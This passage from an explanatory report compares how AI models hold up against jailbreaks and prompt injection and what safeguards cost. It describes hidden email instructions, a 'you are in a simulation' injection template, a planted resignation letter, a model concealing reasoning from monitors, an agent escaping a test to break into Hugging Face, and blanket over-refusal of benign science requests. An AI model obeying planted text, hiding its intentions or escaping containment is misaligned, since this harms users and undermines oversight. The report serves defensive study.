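| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

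These prices depend on the assumptions. For example, an attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay $954 instead of $206 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions widely, but the ranking of the models never changed.

The prices also leave out labour and apply only to someone who already has FAR.AI's tools. More importantly, the $14,000 limit is for an attacker who picks combinations at random from FAR.AI's collection. An attacker who learns from each refusal might pay much less or never succeed, and the calculation can't show which.

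### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires companies to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets practical help in the five domains. FAR.AI considers this achievable because leading companies already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. FAR.AI also suggests that governments could require AI systems they buy to meet the standard.

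Timm and colleagues point out that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure, because the standard covers only static attacks. A failure is more informative, since it means attackers can break the model with techniques that its competitors already withstand. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI deliberately did not make the test as hard as it could have.

Grok's results show why a model needs testing in every domain. In biology, the expert found ten universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the expert found about as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more.

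### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July 2026, just after its release, and found no universal jailbreak. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model searched for software flaws and developed ways to exploit them, and they did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI most wants to prevent this kind of misuse, since a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of steps.

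The results probably differ mainly because AISI's testers could adapt their attacks. Timm and colleagues fixed each of their 1,500 attacks in advance and sent the same follow-up messages whatever the model answered. They left out adaptive methods because searching against a live model for every attack and goal would have cost too much, although they note that such methods can work especially well against the most robust models.

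AISI also had information that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI gave AISI's testers the exact wording of its policies, the written reasoning of the model that checks for misuse, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. With this, a tester can tell which safeguard blocked an attack and why. An ordinary customer would probably take longer and could lose their account. The system card doesn't report how long AISI would have needed without this access, so readers can't separate the effect of adapting from the effect of inside information.

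FAR.AI also tested the model later, after OpenAI had worked to fix each jailbreak that AISI reported before launch. But AISI expects that further testing would find similar jailbreaks. The same thing had happened with GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify whether the final version worked. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either.

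OpenAI's own automated search had a similar outcome. OpenAI tried the best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With the blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it solved none. OpenAI had fixed this particular jailbreak, but the test didn't measure how GPT-5.6 Sol would fare against an attack adapted to the new safeguards.

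Automated attacks can also defeat strong classifiers without help from the company. The UK AI Security Institute showed this in February 2026 with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Claude Fable 5's clean result needs a similar qualification. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 and that the US government restricted it three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic dealt with the problem, and FAR.AI tested the repaired system two weeks later. An announcement like this is evidence that a jailbreak existed, but unlike a published test, it doesn't show how hard the jailbreak was to find or how many requests it worked on.

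FAR.AI's results show that recombining known tricks now achieves little against the best-defended models, but AISI's show that skilled people with time and inside information can still jailbreak at least one of them.

### Newer models are not always harder to break

Robustness can also get worse from one version of a model to the next. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. It used 7,826 harmful requests on subjects ranging from malware and child safety to insults and copyright. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks without a human expert.

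Franco used five language models, each from a different company, as judges and counted an attack as successful only if at least four rated the answer harmful. The success rates for tree search and persuasion are shares of harmful requests, while those for fixed templates are shares of attempts, because Franco tried six templates on each request.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
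|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which adapts to the model's answers | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion, in one message with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Fixed templates, such as encodings and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Fixed templates almost never worked, which fits FAR.AI's results for the same two models. The adaptive search succeeded much more often, usually within its first one or two rounds of changes. But against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive message worked almost as often as the adaptive search.

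Part of Fable 5's advantage came from blank responses, which it gave to 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. A classifier may have caused some of these blanks. When Franco counted only the attempts that received an answer, tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), and somewhat more often against Fable 5.1 (12.1%). Persuasion success rates still differed, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. The unadjusted rates are the better measure of protection, because a blank is as useless to an attacker as a refusal, but the adjusted rates help explain where the protection comes from.

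Success rates varied by subject, which a company would miss if it checked only the overall rate. Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety, where tree search succeeded on 5.5% of requests, down from 10.2%. But when Franco combined the two attacks against Fable 5.1, they succeeded on 45.6% of requests for help with psychological manipulation, the highest rate for any subject in the study. Opus 4.8's worst subject was phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, and Fable 5's was misinformation, at 21.7%.

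The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 isn't entirely fair, because Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker could have raised Fable 5.1's attack success rates, though that wouldn't explain why it did better on child safety. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. The judges also differed greatly in strictness, with the most lenient confirming 66.5% of the suspected successes and the strictest only 20.0%. Fable 5 ranked as the most robust however many judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when only one or two had to.

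Franco's conclusion that even the best models are "reliably breakable" under sustained automated attack is too strong for the kind of misuse that companies fear most. A person planning a weapon needs a technique that keeps working, but the attacking model had to write a new attack for each request, and even its best method failed on more than 90% of requests. The study also didn't try to reproduce all the filters and monitoring that surround a product. On cybersecurity, where Anthropic has concentrated much of its protection, Fable 5's combined rate was only 0.3%. But for harms that require only one answer, such as a convincing piece of disinformation, a success rate of a few percent is a real weakness.

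Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 for approved organisations, without submitting it to AISI, which could have provided another check on this generation of Claude models. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI.

According to OpenAI's own findings, GPT-6 Astra, which it released the same month, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long tasks (*Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI adds that Astra can refuse more dual-use requests from users whom the company considers high-risk. When the models were tested without their outer safeguards, Sol had resisted long, adaptive jailbreaks only about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI had made more progress with the outer safeguards, such as classifiers that read the model's internal activity, but for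 Astra it put more work into the model itself.

The same overview reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI observed this mostly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it may not affect ordinary use. But a jailbreak that got the model to hide its intentions would make Gleave's preferred safeguard, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, less effective.

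FAR.AI's July results don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which came out later. Franco's results are a reason not to assume that a new version is at least as robust as its predecessor.

### Company, subject and attacker

Results from other testers confirm that a model's security depends heavily on which company made it. F5 Labs (2026), part of a security vendor, scores models separately for capability and security. In July the latest flagship models were close in capability, with average performance of roughly 38% to 53%, but their security scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. In August F5 Labs added Claude Fable 5, which scored highest for security, and Grok 4.5, which scored lowest. FAR.AI had found the same extremes using different attacks.

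The settings a customer chooses can matter almost as much. Cisco tested 15 hosted models from an earlier generation, including Grok 4.1 Fast. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode lowered the success rate of attacks spread over several messages by about 45 percentage points. A person using an app built on the model might be unable to tell which setting its developer chose.

Robustness also varies by subject within the same product. OpenAI reports that the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones in tests on deliberately difficult examples. The two sets may not be equally difficult, but the gap is consistent with AISI's finding that biology is usually the best-defended subject and with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models on its leaderboard.

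Even in biology, a model that is hard to jailbreak can still answer some dangerous requests directly, so an attacker doesn't always need a jailbreak. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests made without a jailbreak, while the best models refuse over 90%. FAR.AI found that its own harmful requests rarely succeeded without a jailbreak, so the two organisations probably chose different kinds of request. SecureBio's result suggests that OpenAI chose a more permissive threshold for refusal than some of its competitors.

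A model's robustness also depends on how persistent the attacker is, which single-message tests can miss. In Cisco's tests, single-message attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% against GPT-5.4, but the rates rose to 11.2% and 24.7% when the attacker could continue the conversation. They rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. Amazon's three Nova models, however, did worse against single messages. Across all 15 models, attacks spread over a conversation succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time.

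Skill is harder to measure because attackers can borrow it, as AISI's expert did in the ten-minute test.

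## How well AI agents resist instructions hidden in the material they read

Someone attempting prompt injection usually can't see what happens to the text they plant, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak sees the model's answers. But prompt injection has a simpler goal, because the model only has to take one wrong action with somebody else's account rather than give pages of expert advice.

### Why the attack is possible

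Suppose Rosa has an AI assistant that can read her email and send replies. She asks it to summarise her unread messages. One is from a stranger and includes a line asking any AI assistant that reads it to send him a recipe for lemon cake.

The assistant's software puts everything the model needs into one long sequence of text. The company's standing instructions come first, then descriptions of the available tools, then Rosa's request. When the model calls the tool for reading email, the software adds the messages to the end of the same sequence. The model then predicts what should come next, which might be a summary or a call to the sending tool with a recipe in it. If it is a call to the sending tool, the software sends the recipe, because Rosa has allowed the assistant to send email and the software has no record of whose idea the message was.

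Markers in the sequence show where each part begins, so the model has some evidence that the line about cake came from an email. Training makes the model likely to respect the markers but doesn't guarantee it. Older software had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited by typing database commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, they can't reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

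The assistant can't ignore every instruction in an email. If a colleague emails Rosa to ask for the sales figures by Friday and she tells the assistant to deal with it, the assistant has to do what the email asks. Whether an instruction is an attack depends on what Rosa wants, so the same wording can be an attack in one email and a legitimate request in another.

Agents that keep notes between sessions are exposed for longer. In a survey of jailbreaks against agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe attacks that plant text in an agent's memory during one task and take effect in a later one. Rosa's assistant might store the line about cake and act on it next week, but only if it happens to retrieve that note.

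### Training models to rank their instructions

Developers train models to put the company's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything they find in a web page or email. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a hidden instruction to send a recipe, training rewards the model for finishing the summary and penalizes it for sending the recipe.

OpenAI generates much of its training material with the automated attacker from the *GPT-Red* project. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of that attacker's attempts to plant instructions in outside material, up from 96.23%. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

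As with jailbreaks, training works best against attacks that resemble the training examples. In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board where messages encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time, although it had resisted the automated attacker's injections very well. GPT-6 Astra never followed them. OpenAI had revised this test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use, but it does show that a model can resist one kind of injection well and another badly. GMagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* adds that OpenAI still needs human testers for attacks that use images or unfold over several turns. Image attacks matter a great deal for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen.

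### Detectors and requests for confirmation

A filter can screen outside text before an agent acts on it. OpenAI says in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that such filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because these now resemble the tricks con artists play on people. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looked like an ordinary follow-up to a meeting and assured the assistant that it had permission to process an employee's details. The attack worked half the time in testing. Such an email is harder to catch than an obviously out-of-place request, because the filter has to judge whether the sender is lying, often without the context to do so.

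OpenAI therefore also checks what leaves the system. If the agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation, a safeguard called Safe Url either shows the user what would be sent and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. The safeguard doesn't have to recognise the attack, so a persuasive email doesn't help the attacker get past it.

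Confirmation depends on the user paying attention. If Rosa has to approve thirty actions a day, she may stop reading them, and an agent that works overnight has nobody to ask. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives some idea of how much confirmation helps. OpenAI placed agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted how often they did something the user hadn't authorised or wouldn't want. It tested them with and without a written policy telling them when to stop and ask. The tests cover careless mistakes as well as manipulation, so the rates don't measure injection alone.

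| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved the older model's overall rate but made little difference to the newer one's, except in transactions. Better training had already removed most of the mistakes that asking the user would have caught. The figures don't include how often the agents interrupted their users, so a customer can't tell from them how disruptive the policy would be.

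### Designs that keep outside text away from decisions

The safest defense is to take away one of the agent's abilities. If Rosa's assistant can read email but not send it, the stranger can't get his recipe, but Rosa has to send every reply herself. In OpenAI's terms, an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that can do damage. A developer who removes either one stops the attack but also loses every legitimate task that needs both.

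A less drastic design fixes the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. The agent decides from Rosa's request alone to fetch her unread messages and write a summary. The plan contains no step for sending email, and nothing in the messages can add one. However, Rosa can't tell the assistant to deal with whatever her colleague asks for, because the right steps would then depend on what the colleague wrote.

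CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, extends this idea. One model sees Rosa's request but none of her email, and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the emails and can pick out a date or an address, but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks fixed rules before every action.

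Suppose Rosa asks for the sales report to be sent to the address in Ben's latest email. A planted line might cause the second model to return a stranger's address instead. The software still records that the address came from an email, so a rule can block a confidential report from being sent there or require Rosa's approval first.

CaMeL's guarantees cover only the agent's actions, so a malicious email could still make Rosa's summary false. Somebody also has to write the rules, and strict rules bring back the frequent requests for approval. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system, which is a modest loss for a much stronger kind of protection. But the design is poorly suited to open-ended jobs in which each step depends on the last document the agent read, and a fixed set of tasks may contain few of these.

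### The public competition of 2025

In late 2025 Gray Swan ran a three-week public contest with AISI and several of the companies whose models it tested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. In each of the 41 scenarios, the agent either used tools such as email or a shop's ordering system, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen.

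To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something specific and harmful, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read or inserting a backdoor into a program. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to show no sign of the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

About 3% of all attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models look much weaker when the results are counted by scenario. Participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

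The rule about concealment lowers these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply didn't reveal the attack. In the other cases an attentive user could have noticed something wrong, but only after the action. In experiments with two small models, Mia and colleagues found that a defence could make the final answer safe while the agent's planning, memory or use of tools remained compromised. A tester who read only final answers would have missed this.

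The participants saw the conversation leading up to the planted text and were told exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool. But each attacker controlled only one piece of outside material and couldn't follow it up after the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for one-shot attacks like these, and warn against reading them as a measure of how often attacks succeed in real use.

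They also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Someone who plants text on a public web page can't choose which company's agent will read it, but these results suggest that an attack developed against a strong model can work on many others.

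### Results for newer models

Gray Swan held five more rounds between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Gray Swan then replayed 1,810 attacks from the first two against OpenAI's models. Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which Gray Swan tested with safeguards switched on.

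These attacks are static because people wrote them before either model came out, yet they did better than OpenAI's own attacker. If each attempt had succeeded 0.21% of the time, as in OpenAI's internal test, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would have been about 3%. The two tests used different scenarios, so the gap may have several causes, but it fits OpenAI's admission that it still needs human testers.

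The type of agent can matter more than the number of attack attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

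Anthropic's later models appear more resistant, but its figures are hard to compare across releases. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy citing the Claude Fable 5 system card, gives a success rate for adaptive attacks on coding agents of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, in a test with 200 attempts at each scenario. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero, so either Opus 4.8 was weaker or Anthropic had made the test harder. Anthropic also reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on Gray Swan's injection benchmark.

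All of these tests put models in artificial scenarios. Reflection AI and other developers are now sponsoring a three-week bounty in which the public attacks the agent products that customers use. The bounty should give better evidence of how well customers are protected, because the attacks will also test the safeguards around the model.

### Whether anyone expects a complete solution

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Tech Digest reports that security researchers soon showed that instructions hidden in documents could change its behaviour. That December, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had said much the same earlier that month. Experts quoted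 in Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) called the risks "a feature not a bug".

OpenAI's post described an attack that its automated attacker had found. A planted email told the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. At the time, it hoped mainly to find new attacks before criminals did, using its access to the agent's private reasoning and far more computing power than most attackers have.

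By March 2026 OpenAI was putting more weight on limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. It compared an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer knows some customers will lie, so it caps the refunds any one worker can give. OpenAI still expected the most intelligent models to resist manipulation better than people do, but added that relying on this would not always be feasible or cost-effective. The two positions are compatible, since training makes successful attacks rarer and limits make each one less harmful. The later position is more realistic given Claude Opus 4.6's results on screen-based tasks, where a patient attacker usually succeeded.

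### Whether companies have better reasons to fix it

Blocking an injection protects a company's own customer, unlike blocking a jailbreak, which mostly protects other people. If companies neglect robustness because it competes with product goals, their defenses against injection should be stronger than their defenses against jailbreaks.

The argument about incentives holds up well for model training. An agent that ignores the stranger's request still gives Rosa her summary, so resisting injection is part of doing the job. It mostly avoids the tradeoff that refusals involve, between helping with malicious requests and refusing legitimate ones. In Anthropic's results, Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust to injection than its predecessor and refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Without its outer safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate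 and dual-use security work more often than any other model Anthropic compared it with, and refused malicious requests least often. Yet it did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic reported, although Anthropic noted that it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Companies face the same conflict between safety and usefulness when they decide how much an agent may do. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, check every confirmation request, and avoid broad instructions such as "review my email and take whatever action is needed." But agents are useful largely because they can follow broad instructions. OpenAI launched Atlas while it was still vulnerable to hidden instructions and kept promoting it as an agent that works inside users' own accounts, presumably because a safer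 agent that constantly asked permission would have attracted fewer users.

Customers are also poorly placed to demand better protection, because an agent that conceals an attack leaves them with no reason to complain or switch to a competitor. Some of the harm falls on other people. A backdoor planted by a coding agent endangers everyone who uses the program, and a leak of Rosa's inbox would expose messages that her friends and colleagues wrote in confidence.

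Outsiders can't easily compare spending, though OpenAI has used a lot of computing power on automated searches for both injections and jailbreaks. Cooperation is easier to see, since rival companies sponsor the same injection contests. After the 2025 contest, Gray Swan gave each company the attacks on its own models and gave the British and American government institutes the full set. But people who report jailbreaks through the weapons bounties may not be free to warn a second company.

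The results don't clearly show that models resist injections better than jailbreaks. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, failures fell by 79% on OpenAI's set of recorded cyber jailbreaks and by 69% on Gray Swan's recorded injections. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. Injection success rates per attempt in the 2025 contest covered a similar range, 0.5% to 8.5%, though the models were a year older and the attacks were very different.

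In 2025 the worst company's rate of successful injections was 17 times the best company's. The rates should have been closer together if protecting customers were a strong enough motive by itself. Google has since narrowed the gap. When Gray Swan replayed the contest's successful attacks, they worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, which was released the same month as Gemini 3 Pro.

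## What robustness costs a product

Safeguards against misuse use computing power and staff time, reduce customers' goodwill and sometimes cause weeks of delay. Anthropic has published the most figures, so the best evidence concerns the classifiers that screen requests to its Claude models.

### Computing and delay

In early 2025 these classifiers were expensive. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the version they considered practical added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together, later raised the cost of checking by 50%.

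Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computing required by running the compute-heavy classifier only on suspicious conversations. The table shows how much computing each system needs, relative to the original pair of classifiers, and what share of customers' queries it refuses.

| System | Computing, relative to the original pair | Queries refused in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
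| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the old classifiers' usage, not the model's. If the old pair added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the new system adds about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's estimate of 1%.

The probe itself requires almost no computation. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

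The refusal rate improved less than compute use did. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.38% is also a rough estimate of the increase in refusals, based on about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

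A classifier can also slow a product down. If it checks only complete answers, and the model generates 50 tokens a second, the user waits 20 seconds before seeing any of a 1,000-token answer. Anthropic's classifiers avoid this delay because they score the answer as the model generates it.

### A few attackers among a million requests

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly legitimate requests, because attackers are rare. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops about 9.5 attacks and about 5,000 legitimate requests. In general, the share of blocked requests that are malicious is

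$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

where π is the share of all requests that are malicious, *r* is the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. Here the result is 0.19%, so only about one blocked request in 530 comes from an attacker.

The company can change these numbers by moving the threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a request. Suppose the scores of legitimate and malicious requests follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the middle row of the table matches the example. Suppose also that some attackers send malicious requests and disguise them well enough to lower the requests' scores by one and a half standard deviations.

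| Legitimate requests blocked, per million | Undisguised attacks stopped, out of 10 | Disguised attacks stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (0.05%) | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 (0.5%) | 9.5 | 5.6 |
| 50,000 (5%) | 9.95 | 8.6 |

Lowering the threshold from the middle row to the bottom one blocks another 45,000 legitimate requests. If attackers don't disguise their requests, this stops less than half an additional attack, which is far too little to justify the change. If they do, it stops three more attacks, with about 15,000 legitimate requests blocked for each. A wide safety margin is therefore mainly a defence against jailbreaks, since the classifier would catch most undisguised attacks anyway.

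Whether stopping one attack is worth 15,000 wrong blocks depends on the attack. If each wrong block loses a dollar of business, stopping the attack costs $15,000. That is worth paying if the attack might have helped someone start a pandemic, but not if it would have done $1,000 of damage, which was Greenblatt's estimate (now probably too low) for a malicious hacking query.

A company can also make each mistake less disruptive to users. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so the share of sessions rerouted by mistake must be lower. The 5% figure can't be compared with the 0.05% of queries above, because a session may contain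 many queries.

### Who gets blocked

Classifiers block some customers more than others, and an average over all customers hides this. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. Fable 5's classifiers were much broader. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked the model about sake fermentation, it classified the question as biology and switched him to a weaker model.

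Test scores show how much help a scientist could lose to safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which put it in second place. When testers counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 55.56% and its rank to 94th. The safeguards must have blocked roughly four in ten of these questions, though none of them is a request for help with a weapon.

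Falling back to another model reduces the loss. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did itself, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards sent to it. The combined rate was 22.0%, so diversion lowered the overall pass rate by less than a percentage point, if the diverted tasks were about as hard as the others. That still left Fable 5 two points behind GPT-5.5, when the two would otherwise have been close.

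### Staff time and release dates

Building good safeguards takes people away from other work. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from several teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Gleave says a new safeguard takes about a year. Companies could shorten that time by sharing their collections of requests that models should refuse, though publishing a list of the most dangerous questions might help attackers.

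Some over-refusal results from releasing a model early rather than from robustness itself, because a company can launch with a crude classifier and refine it later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by "weeks or months". In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), the company acknowledged that it would block some harmless requests at first because it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could.

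Anthropic tried another shortcut by silently giving worse answers to users who wanted help training advanced language models. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, "which takes time to get right". A hidden safeguard can be narrower and ready sooner. Researchers were furious, partly because they could no longer trust their own tests of the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after the launch, Anthropic gave in and promised a visible fallback instead.

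That episode limits how far a company can follow McKenzie and colleagues' advice to hide which layer blocked a request. Customers may accept unexplained refusals, but they did not accept a safeguard acting without their knowledge.

### Why a wide margin costs more in cybersecurity

Gleave says wide safety margins work in biology but can't work in cybersecurity. The code of a rootkit, malware that hides deep inside an operating system, is similar to that of a driver, which lets the operating system control a device. Much of the money is also in programming, because companies pay heavily for coding agents.

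Suppose 2% of a product's requests concern biology and 40% concern programming, and a wide margin blocks a tenth of the legitimate requests in whichever subject it covers. It would block 0.2% of all requests if it covered biology and 4% if it covered programming, many of them from the best customers.

The overlap is clear from the way Anthropic sorts cyber requests for Fable 5's classifiers:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
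|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until the company can identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow in principle, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

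Security professionals do the high-risk work every day. They differ from criminals in having permission from the system's owner, which a classifier can't verify from the code and the conversation alone. A more accurate classifier would help distinguish low-risk work from benign work, but some of the problem would remain no matter how accurate it became.

Blocking cyber requests can also make the public less safe, so over-refusal is more than a commercial problem. After an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's investigators had to use an open-weight model because closed models refused to help analyse the attack, according to Gleave.

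A wide margin can block important work in biology too. Researchers grow dangerous viruses to make live vaccines, and Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating a toxic component of snake venom. A wide margin in biology does little harm to a product mainly because few customers do such work.

### Why some companies protect biology and not chemistry

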